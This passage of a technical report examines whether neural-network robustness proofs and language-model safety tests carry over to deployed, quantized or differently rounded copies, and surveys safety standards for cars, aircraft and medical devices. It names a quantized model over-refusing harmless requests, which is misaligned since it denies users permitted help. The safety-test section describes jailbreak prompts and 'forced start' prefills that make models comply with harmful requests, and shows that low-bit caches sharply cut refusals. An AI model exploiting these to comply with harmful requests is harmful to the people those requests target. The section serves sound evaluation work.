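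The app also needs a fallback backend, usually the CPU, as in the Core ML case from the phone study. A runtime's automatic fallback usually responds to a missing operator or a failed start and doesn't detect wrong answers, so the app itself has to switch when a known-answer test fails. The CPU is often slower and uses more battery. It can also have faults, so the app should run the same test there before showing the user an answer.

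## Do proofs and safety evaluations hold for the copy that users run?

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries. For small models, developers can sometimes prove that no small change to an input will alter the model's decision, but this guarantee can fail on a real device even when the mathematics is correct. Developers of language models mostly rely on tests, which they often run on a different copy of the model from the one on people's phones and laptops.

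### What a robustness proof establishes

Suppose a model *N* classifies a picture *x*. A robustness proof establishes that the model gives the same answer for every input *x′* within a distance ε of *x*:

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{argmax} N(x') = \operatorname{argmax} N(x)$$

Here argmax means the label with the highest score. Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.1 and distance means the largest change to any pixel, the proof covers every picture made by brightening or darkening each pixel by up to 0.1. Nobody could test them all, because even with only two allowed values per pixel there would be about 10²³⁶ pictures.

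Verifiers are programs that find such proofs. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that isn't robust, and complete if it can certify every input that is. Complete verifiers tend to be slow. Faster ones calculate a limit on how much the scores can change, and sometimes fail to certify a robust input. One kind uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how quickly the top label's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is *m*, the answer is safe as long as *m* > *L*ε. For example, if *m* = 1, *L* = 2 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 0.6, so the top label stays ahead.

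A robust answer can still be wrong. For example, a model may label a cracked bottle "intact" and give every similar picture the same label. The proof also doesn't cover the steps that turn a picture into the array of numbers the model receives. If an app scales the pixels to the wrong range, the input will probably be far outside the region the proof covers.

### Certified answers that change on real hardware

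Most verifiers treat the network as a mathematical function computed with exact numbers. A device only approximates that function because it rounds after most steps, and the result depends on the platform. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether this matters for MIPVerify, a complete verifier.

They trained two small networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object), and took 32 certified pictures for each. They dimmed each picture until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Then they searched within the certified distance for a picture that the real program classified differently. They did this for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs, for a total of 320 cases.

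The search succeeded in 82 cases (26%). It succeeded most often with Winograd convolution, in 32 of 64 cases, compared with 8 to 18 for each of the other methods. Winograd convolution is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. MIPVerify ran out of time in some of the unsuccessful cases, so a longer search might have succeeded in more.

Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, a faster, incomplete verifier. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so it was conservative enough to avoid certifying the borderline cases. That protection disappeared when the researchers designed the network as well as the input.

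Jia and Rinard reject allowing for rounding errors by proving robustness for a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. They note that nobody has shown that so small a margin is enough, and that some networks magnify these errors.

### Why exact arithmetic in the verifier is not enough

A verifier runs on a computer too, so its own rounding can cause mistakes. An obvious solution is to make the verifier calculate exactly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this solves a different problem. Their argument goes roughly like this:

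1. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output in exact arithmetic, and *r*(*x*, *E*) its output in an environment *E*, which includes the number format, the hardware and the order of operations.
2. An exact verifier proves something about *f*, for example that the top label's lead is always positive.
3. Users receive *r*, which usually differs from *f*.
4. The proof therefore says nothing certain about what users receive, unless the device also calculates exactly or someone has limited the difference between *r* and *f*.

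Suppose one label's score is the earlier bfloat16 sum, 1 + 0.0016 + 0.0027, and another's is 1. An exact verifier correctly finds that the first label leads by 0.0043. A device that adds the terms from left to right in bfloat16 gets a tie and may choose the second label. More precision in the verifier can't prevent this, because the rounding happens on the device.

Some verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. The resulting interval contains the exact result, but it can miss a result that the device produces by adding in another order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 involves no rounding, so the interval contains only 1. A device that computes 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gets 0, because the sum in brackets rounds to −100,000,000.

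Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the environment that runs them, and used them to test eight verifiers in ten configurations. One network classified 98.11% of MNIST digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the ten configurations detected the problem. The researchers also made three networks that were sensitive to the order of addition. All ten configurations detected the problem in the easiest network, four detected it in the second, and none detected it in the hardest. The hardest network showed no fault in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but a sound verifier still should not have certified it.

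These are worst cases, and they matter most to someone who accepts a model from a stranger. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, has better evidence for people who train their own models. He examined a certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic and whose code has been formally verified. For three ordinary 32-bit networks at the usual distances, he searched around every certified test image and found no wrong certificate. Wrong certificates existed only at distances of about 0.000002 or less, which are too small to matter in practice.

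Murray then altered the networks' weights to magnify their rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now wrong. Among the certificates for clothing pictures, 2.5% were wrong, as were 7.9% of those for CIFAR-10. The exact certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones, as expected from Szász and colleagues' argument.

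Makers of newer tools sometimes acknowledge this limitation. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents a system that lets a company prove a network's robustness without revealing its weights. The system's bounds on the network's outputs differ from an ordinary verifier's by only a few per cent, but the paper does not claim to prove the quantized network robust.

### Limits that hold for any order of addition

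One reply to Szász and colleagues is to calculate how far rounding could ever move the result. Suppose a layer adds *n* products, and each operation has a relative rounding error of at most *u*. Whatever order the device uses, the total error is at most

$$(1+u)^n - 1$$

times the sum of the products' sizes (apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero). For a layer with 3,072 inputs, this comes to about 0.018% in 32-bit arithmetic. In float16 it is about 350%, which is useless.

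Murray carries such limits through every layer and subtracts them from the lead:

$$m - L\varepsilon - (E_x + E_{\text{region}}) > 0$$

The check needs two error terms because it compares two runs of the network. The measured lead *m* at the original picture may be too high by *E*ₓ, and at some other picture in the region, rounding may reduce the lead by as much as *E*_region. In the earlier example, the lead was 1 and could shrink by 0.6. If each error term is 0.05, at least 0.3 of the lead remains and the certificate is still valid. If each is 0.25, the check fails, even though the answer may well be robust.

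The drawback is therefore fewer certificates. The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray could certify. For the last column, he reduced the error terms by also running each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference.

| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| MNIST digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
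| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

Each input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a preparation step of up to about three minutes per network. The smallest network has 216,000 parameters, and the widest, for the particle physics data, has roughly 4 million. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its pictures contain more numbers, so there is more rounding relative to the small changes that the certificate has to cover. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-character network has the same architecture and loses only about 1 point.

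An older tool, GPUPoly, did much worse. Even when Murray deliberately undercounted its rounding errors, GPUPoly kept only 1% to 70% of its correct, certified answers on four of the five image tasks, and it needed 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a server GPU. Murray describes GPUPoly as sound for floating-point execution, but DeepPoly, the method it implements, missed the problem in two of Szász and colleagues' four networks. They probably mean different things by "sound", since a verifier can account for rounding in one order of addition without covering all the others.

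Murray's certificates should carry over between any two platforms that round as the method assumes and use the same weights. Phones often don't meet that condition, as the NPU tests for *MLVC* showed. The method certified nothing in float16, and it doesn't cover fused operators or the special kernels on GPUs and accelerators. Even on an ordinary computer, Murray avoided TensorFlow because it replaces very small 32-bit numbers with zero. His certifier currently handles only fully connected networks, so it could not process the convolutional network that Szász and colleagues used.

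### Integer-only networks

Another solution is to avoid floating-point numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided that no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for networks that still use floating-point hardware. If all of a layer's inputs and weights are multiples of 0.1, every exact result is a multiple of 0.01. As long as the device's error stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest 0.01 removes it.

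*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that verifying such a network is no harder in principle than verifying one with exact arithmetic, provided the requirements can be written as linear inequalities, as in the MNIST example above. But verification with exact arithmetic can already take time that grows exponentially with the network's size, so this result doesn't make large networks practical to verify.

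A developer also has to check that a "quantized" network uses only integer arithmetic. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), for example, deals with networks that store their weights as integers but convert them back to floating point to calculate, so the order of addition still affects their results. When an integer-only network scales a layer's total back to 8 bits, two runtimes have to round the same way for a proof to cover both.

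The proof also has to cover the quantized weights, because a proof about the original network doesn't carry over to them. Rane's tests showed that converters can turn the same original into quantized copies that behave very differently. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) is one of several works that try to limit the error quantization introduces. According to Murray, methods that compare an original with its quantized version generally assume that both run in exact arithmetic, so they don't account for the device's rounding.

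### Runtimes that repeat every bit

Szász and colleagues accept that interval arithmetic can be sound if the device always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order, precision and rounding exactly. Cankaya's bit-identical results suggest that the first requirement can be met.

The second half is harder because it requires knowing what the device does at every step, and NVIDIA doesn't document how its matrix units round internally. Repeatability also applies to only one configuration at a time. The company with the conveyor belt could keep its embedded computer unchanged and verify the network for that machine. This approach wouldn't work for an Android app when each phone compiles the model itself, because a system software update may change the order of operations.

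### Proofs about the program itself

A verifier could also examine the deployed program instead of the network's formula. Verifiers for ordinary C code already do this and can model floating-point arithmetic exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code.

The function SoftSign, *x* / (|*x*| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit arithmetic. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would therefore fail on the device. A known violation may also not appear after a network is translated into code. When the researchers translated 208 networks and requirements with known violations into C, they could not reproduce the violations for two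 of them.

On average, the eight programs reached the correct verdict for 11% of the examples and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They reached no usable verdict on the rest, even with 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each example. The largest network had 170,000 parameters, and the programs couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues conclude that the programs are not ready for this task, though the one whose history they traced has improved unevenly since 2018.

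Better tools would close only part of the gap, because the C code has to match what runs on the device, and many phone and GPU runtimes use vendor kernels that nobody outside the vendor can inspect.

### Checking each answer as it arrives

A system can also handle doubtful inputs separately instead of proving anything about them in advance. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) applies the earlier margin rule (a lead is safe if it is more than twice the largest possible error) to quantization. Inputs with small leads go to the original model. Rerouting 25% of inputs recovered 85–93% of the accuracy lost to quantization, and rerouting 10% recovered 62–76%.

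The system is useful but offers no guarantee, because the researchers chose the threshold from sample data rather than from a proven limit on the error. It also needs access to the original model, which may not fit on a phone.

### Does quantization make a language model less safe?

A typical safety test for a language model consists of sending it several hundred harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Developers usually run such tests on the full-precision model. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people who run chat models on laptops and phones generally use 4-bit copies, often made by someone else.

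He compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized copies in two kinds of test. In one, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. In the other, they received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already in place. This "forced start" measures how easily a model can be kept from refusing. The table shows how much more or less often the 4-bit copies complied than the originals.

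| Model | Forced start | Jailbreak prompts |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. The 4-bit Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so the model hadn't simply become safer.

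To learn why the two models' results changed differently, Kaya gave the models artificial errors of the same size as the real rounding errors but in a random pattern. The results changed in both directions, and the changes averaged close to zero. When he reversed the real error, the estimated effect also reversed. Each copy's specific rounding error seems to matter more than the number of bits, which would explain why studies of different copies disagree.

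*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. According to Kaya's summary, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) covered 66 quantized copies and found that no method was consistently safest. He also reports that in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), some methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while llama.cpp's popular Q4_K_M format changed them by at most 3 points. In Kaya's own tests, Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either of the two models that had shifted. The format therefore looks relatively safe, though the evidence covers few models.

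Quality checks can miss these changes. Kaya made a version of Llama with half the real rounding error. Its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. In other cases, a copy lost more quality than the rest, but its refusals did not change.

The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. A language model judged most of the replies. For Qwen2.5-3B, its labels gave a shift of 6.2 points, while those from Kaya, the only human rater, gave 19.4 (confidence interval 6 to 33). Many replies also reached the 128-token limit, so the two sets of labels often differed on replies that had only begun to comply.

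### Engine settings, runtimes and providers

The engine can leave the weights the same but change the precision of other values. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the effects of storing the key-value cache with fewer bits. The table shows, for five of the models tested, how many of 320 harmful requests each refused.

| Model | 16-bit cache | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
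| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Refusal rates hardly changed with 8 or 4 bits. With 3 bits, DeepSeek refused much less, but Llama refused more. With 2 bits, all five models refused far less.

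Stable overall rates hid many changes in individual replies, much as stable accuracy does. With a 4-bit cache, DeepSeek's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, but it complied with about 22 of the 166 requests it had previously refused. It must therefore have refused about 15 that it had previously answered. Some of this may be harmless noise. In Kaya's tests, 3% to 10% of replies received a different label even with 8-bit copies, without a significant change in the overall rate. But a small change in the average provides little reassurance if one of the 22 requests is especially dangerous.

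There is less evidence about runtimes. Kaya found no significant difference in compliance when he ran the same 16-bit weights in MLX and llama.cpp, but he made only two such comparisons and could have missed a difference of a few points. A large difference in safety scores is at least possible, given the gap between engines' maths scores in *The Silent Hyperparameter*.

None of these studies compares companies that host the same model. Customers often can't see which engine, precision or cache setting a provider uses, and Anthropic's 2025 faults showed that one provider's replies can vary with the hardware. Until someone compares providers, a model's safety score on one is weak evidence about its safety on another.

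### What carries over and what needs another test

How far a result carries over depends on what changed between the copy that the developer examined and the copy that people run.

| Evidence | Carries over to | Needs repeating after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness proof that assumes exact arithmetic | No real device, strictly speaking | A separate check of rounding is always necessary |
| Robustness proof that includes rounding in any order | Platforms with the same weights and the assumed arithmetic | Quantization, a change of number format, or an optimizer that alters the weights |
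| Proof about an integer-only network | Runtimes with the same integer and rounding rules | Any new quantization |
| Proof for one exact order of operations | The same hardware, software and batch size | Any change to these |
| Safety test of a language model | The same weights, precision and engine settings | A new quantized copy or lower cache precision |

For ordinary 32-bit classifiers from a trusted source, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic is still good evidence, because Murray found no practical failures. It is much weaker evidence for a network of unknown origin or one that runs in 16 bits. The optimizer can also change the weights. If it merges normalization into a convolution, as many do, the developer should certify the merged network.

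Changing a language model's runtime at the same precision probably requires a smaller check than making a new 4-bit copy. In either case, both versions should receive the same prompts. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the original and 4-bit Llama gave different results on 67 of 400 prompts, and the uncertainty in the change in the jailbreak rate was about 4 percentage points either way. With a separate set of 400 prompts for each version, the uncertainty would have been nearly 7 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,600 shared prompts.

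Including an 8-bit copy as a control, as Kaya did, also helps show how many answers change when the overall rate stays the same. No 8-bit copy in his study had a significant effect after he corrected for the number of tests, so he recommends 8 bits where memory allows. A developer who needs 4 bits has to test the exact file that users will download, and test again if someone makes a new one. Some quantization methods include further training, so the data used for that training matters too. *Q-resafe* (2025) tests such methods with both ordinary and harmful training examples.

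## What do safety standards require of the deployed software?

Long before they used neural networks, makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices had to deal with differences between the software they examined and the software they shipped. A compiler can mistranslate ordinary C code, and a program that works on an engineer's PC can fail on the chip in a braking system. Manufacturers therefore test software on its target hardware, qualify the tools that produce it and control every change. These practices work much better for a company that controls the whole platform than for one whose software runs on customers' own phones.

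### Target tests, tool qualification and change control

**Testing on the target** means running the finished program on the hardware it will use in service. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers run at least some tests this way because some errors appear only there. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that an aircraft maker can use results from another environment only with an argument for why they still hold. An accuracy score from a training server would need such an argument.

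Software tools used in development can introduce errors or fail to detect them. Engineers can either check a tool's output or collect evidence that the tool itself is reliable, which is called **tool qualification**. Aircraft makers don't normally qualify compilers, because they test the compiled program. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases the decision on whether a malfunction of the tool could put an error into safety-related software or hide one, and on how likely a later step is to catch it. The less likely detection is, the more evidence the tool needs.

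A model converter can introduce errors, but a developer can argue that comparing the converted model with the reference implementation on many inputs would catch most of them. This argument doesn't work for a compiler on the user's phone, because the compiler runs after the developer has finished testing.

**Configuration control** means giving an identity, such as a version number or checksum, to every item that affects the software's behaviour. Anyone who changes an item must work out which tests to repeat. These items include compiler settings, and under DO-178C a new compiler version or option can invalidate earlier tests. For a neural network, they should also include the weights, the converter, the sample images used for quantization, the runtime and the code that prepares the input.

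### Road vehicles

The current edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, has no special rules for neural network converters or runtimes. Its general rules for tools, testing and changes apply to them, but those rules assume that people write requirements and then write code to meet them, which is not how a network's weights are produced.

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800), a specification for AI in cars. It adapts ISO 26262 to AI and extends ISO 21448, which deals with functions that can be unsafe even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that fails to recognize an unusual sign. The specification has a clause on confidence in AI frameworks and development tools, and a subclause on retraining, re-approval and re-deployment.

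The clause on frameworks and tools (pages 106 to 110) is much shorter than the one on data (pages 62 to 77). None of the headings mentions converters, compilers, runtimes or quantization. According to ISO's summary, the specification doesn't cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The reason given in the introduction is that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements. Carmakers therefore have to build a safety argument for each project.

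The British standards body BSI has published a worked example about a network that recognizes traffic signs. It covers the network's own shortcomings and assumes that hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform are handled elsewhere. This division of work is reasonable if someone does handle them. But both teams could easily miss a platform-dependent fault if the AI team assumes that the platform works and the platform team tests it without the network.

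### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning, with guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), then gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's web page *WG-114* gave 31 December 2026 instead, and engineers who used the draft still described the work as ongoing in August 2026.

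The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not keep learning in service. It will also go no higher than level C on a scale from E up to A, where A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A network that controls the aircraft directly would probably be out of scope.

Within these limits, the draft directly addresses the difference between the trained and the deployed model. Developers train the model and check its accuracy. They then write an exact description of it, leaving out anything needed only for training, and implement that description on the aircraft's computer. If they can show that the implementation preserves the model's meaning, they don't have to repeat the accuracy tests there. EASA's paper has similar objectives. Neither document prescribes particular tools, and developers have to decide what "preserves" means.

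Valot and colleagues propose four levels of detail for the description:

- Level 0 gives only the mathematics, as in a textbook.
- Level 1 adds the number format and the result when a value is too large for it. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 127 + 1 might stay at 127 or wrap round to −128.
- Level 2 fixes the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximation for functions such as exponentials.
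- Level 3 adds how the hardware executes each step, including fused operators and rounding. At this level, the outputs should be identical to the last bit.

Level 3 is expensive to reach, so in 2025 the researchers suggested an error budget instead. Suppose the designer allows an average error of 0.07 on the model's output scale, and the trained model's average error is 0.053. The deployed model's average error can't exceed the trained model's by more than the largest difference between their outputs:

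$$\text{error}_{\text{deployed}} \le \text{error}_{\text{trained}} + \max_i\, |\hat{y}_{\text{deployed},i} - \hat{y}_{\text{trained},i}|$$

The two copies may therefore differ by up to 0.017 on any input. Other accuracy measures give their own limits, and the developer uses the smallest. For a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, that limit was 0.008. The table compares it with the largest difference between the copies over 4,288 samples.

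| Number format | Where it ran | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
| --- | --- | ---: | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | Embedded chip | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
| float16 | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | Server | 0.02 | No |

Like a count of changed answers, this check needs no correct labels. But engineers measure the largest difference on samples, so a rare input could exceed it. The researchers suggest putting a limit on the probability of this, and they doubt that EASA's verification objective, which covers only the test set, is sufficient for checking an implementation. In their results for a second network with a limit of 0.015, they also mark bfloat16 as failing, although the largest difference they list is 0.01.

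Valot and colleagues used an existing tool to export both networks to ONNX, and always had to alter the file before a code generator would accept it. They point out that nobody can be sure the exported model is equivalent to the original unless the converter is qualified or has enough service history, or someone reviews both versions.

The draft's treatment of hardware is harder to judge. According to the slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, it treats graphics processors and memory as "random hardware". Random failures, such as a worn-out memory cell, affect individual units, whereas a rounding rule or a driver defect affects every unit of the same type. Comparing the outputs of two identical processors would therefore not reveal it. Aviation has a separate standard, DO-254, for design errors in electronic hardware, and the new standard will have to work with it.

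### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including apps that help diagnose disease. Its quality rules incorporate ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate a design on representative examples of the product. The manufacturer of an app that runs on hundreds of phone models must therefore decide which phones are representative and justify that choice.

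The FDA has two nonbinding guidance documents on AI-enabled devices. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft on risks, data and the user interface throughout a product's life. In February 2026, the final version was still on the B-list of the FDA's agenda, which is for guidance the agency will publish as resources permit.

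The other document, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer that changes an approved device generally has to submit a supplement to its application. It can skip this step if the change follows a plan that the FDA has already accepted and the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for the changed device.

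A developer could probably use such a plan for a new converter or runtime. For example, the developer might commit to running 5,000 stored pictures through both versions and releasing the new one only if no diagnosis changes. The plan would help less with operating system updates, because the phone's maker decides when to release them and some patients may install them before the developer has tested them. The FDA has no separate rules for converters or compilers. It also sets no general tolerance for differences between a trained model and its converted copy, so the developer has to propose one.

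The EU's AI Act is broader and less technical. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. A phone's graphics driver is arguably part of that environment. The Act also requires documentation of the intended hardware and the relevant software versions, but has no specific rules for converters, compilers or quantized copies.

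These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft are mainly subject to their own EU safety laws.

### Freezing the platform

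The simplest way to keep test results valid is to keep the platform fixed. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete example, from requirements to tests on aircraft computers. Helicopters have no sensor that weighs them, so crews add up conservative estimates for fuel, passengers and cargo. The researchers' network estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 measurements, such as speed and engine power, at 25 moments over 12 seconds. A terrain warning system could use this estimate, and the researchers assumed the software would need to meet level C.

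This time the researchers required the deployed model's output to match the trained model's bit for bit. They tried nine set-ups, using two embedded processors, three compilers, and either 16-bit integers or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Eight matched on the whole test set. In the ninth, the compiler had fused multiplications with additions, so the rounding differed. Changing a single compiler option to a stricter setting restored the match.

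Because the deployed copy's outputs matched the trained model's on all 2,110 test samples, the researchers could apply the trained model's accuracy results to the copy. The average error was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight, within the 3% limit. With a test set of that size, a mismatch rate of up to about 0.14% on similar inputs could still have gone unnoticed.

The researchers also changed the network to suit the aircraft. Networks of this type normally use exponentials, which take a lot of computing time, and some of their intermediate values have no upper limit. The researchers replaced these steps with functions that cut values off at 0 and 1. This changes what the model computes, so a developer who does it after training has to measure the accuracy again and may have to train the model further.

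The weights are in a separate file, and the computer verifies the file's checksum when it starts. A retrained model can therefore use the same program, though it still has to pass the accuracy tests. New weights also have to stay within the size limit that the researchers used to calculate that no intermediate value would overflow. The researchers rejected the LiteRT and ExecuTorch formats for the aircraft because converting to them adds complexity and the formats are not standardized or suitable for long-term support.

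A frozen platform has drawbacks. A security update can force the company to repeat its tests, and the manufacturer may stop producing the chip. The example also used simple processors. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the aircraft industry is "not yet ready to embed dedicated accelerators".

### Generating C code that engineers can trace

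A general-purpose runtime contains code for many models, which makes it hard to trace an instruction back to a requirement. A code generator avoids this problem by writing a C program for one network, which engineers can then treat much like other aircraft software.

For the helicopter model, Valot and colleagues used Scade, a commercial design tool with a qualified code generator. Because the generator was qualified, they did not have to test each small piece of generated code. But the engineers had to draw the network in Scade themselves and check the drawing against the ONNX file. They could have made a mistake at that stage, so the bit-for-bit comparison was a useful second check.

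ACETONE starts from the model file instead. It reads the network's layers and writes a block of C code for each one, in execution order, so a reviewer can match every block to a layer. It handles only networks without feedback loops, so it cannot handle the helicopter model. Its developers promise that its outputs will be very close to the training framework's, but not that they will be identical. In the 2025 study, ACETONE's code for a three-layer network ran on an embedded chip, and the largest difference in output was 0.0000007.

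Because the generated program has a fixed structure, engineers can also calculate an upper limit on its running time. This matters in an aircraft, where a correct warning may come too late. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to split a network across four processor cores, and tested it on a smaller version of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Their version has two of the branching blocks called inception modules, instead of the original nine.

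The extra cores reduced the calculated worst-case time by only 8%, from 29.0 billion to 26.8 billion processor cycles, because two convolutions at the start took most of the time and each core ran both in full. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the reduction was 46%. On the real chip, a Texas Instruments Keystone II, the measured reductions were 8% for the whole network and 31% for that part. The timing tool did not support the Keystone II, so the worst-case times were calculated for another chip and could not be compared with the measured times. The experiment therefore supports the method but does not establish a worst-case time for the hardware that ran the network.

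Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) worked on graphics processors too. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, they extended another model format so that developers can trace how they divided the work, and implemented an example in CUDA on an NVIDIA Xavier embedded computer. They still had to rely on NVIDIA's own compiler and hardware.

### Operators with exact definitions

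A reviewer can check generated code against a model file only if the file has one clear meaning, and ONNX files often don't. Valot and colleagues found that ONNX's operator definitions sometimes lack critical details and don't state what happens when a result is out of range. The same problem affects proofs about networks. Researchers write questions for verifiers in a language called VNN-LIB, and according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the full meaning of a question depends on the ONNX version, which people sometimes don't record.

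The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group, whose members include Airbus, Thales and several research institutes, is writing a restricted version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. Jenn (2026) explains in *SONNX* that a program that translates a model needs unambiguous rules for the model's format and meaning. The group describes each operator in words, defines it mathematically, gives examples and states explicit restrictions on its inputs.

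Some members have gone further and proved code correct. The repository *SAIV26 / Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* contains operators such as addition and sigmoid, each with an abstract definition and a more detailed version close to C. A proof tool, Why3, checks that the detailed version computes what the definition specifies, and the researchers then extract C code from it. Its only complete network is a logistic regression, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. By comparison, a classifier such as ResNet-18 has many layers and about 11 million weights.

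The proofs could be useful well before anyone verifies a network of that size. Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, an announcement from one of the group's members, suggests using the verified code as an oracle for testing faster implementations. This would help find faults that two ordinary platforms share, because the oracle would not contain the same mistake. The oracle would not need to be fast, since it would run only during tests.

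Although Nicolas Valot is also an author of a paper presenting SONNX, he and his colleagues object that few people in machine learning use the format and that its strict definitions rule out optimizations for particular hardware. The second objection is difficult to avoid, because reordering additions is a common way to make a model faster and also changes the result. A developer could use the strict version as the reference and set a tolerance for the fast one, but this brings back the problem of choosing the tolerance.

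Developers may be able to use both approaches. *Performance first, trust later* (DATE 2026), a conference abstract, describes Aidge, an open toolchain that uses ACETONE's approach and is adopting the Safe ONNX standard.

### A car's computer and an app on customers' phones

Suppose one company sells a system that recognizes road signs and runs on a computer the company installs in the car. Another sells an app that checks photographs for possible skin cancer. Both products use a small image classifier.

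| Requirement | Car's computer | App on customers' phones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the weights, converter and preparation code | Yes | Yes |
| Check the converted model against the reference | Yes | Yes |
| Test on the hardware that users have | On the production computer | Only on a list of supported phones |
| Check the compiler's output | Compile once, then test | Only if the phone compiles nothing or the company has tested that phone |
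| Control changes to the platform | The carmaker approves updates | Only by restricting system versions |
| Guarantee a maximum running time | Possible with a fixed workload | Very difficult, since other apps and heat slow the phone down |

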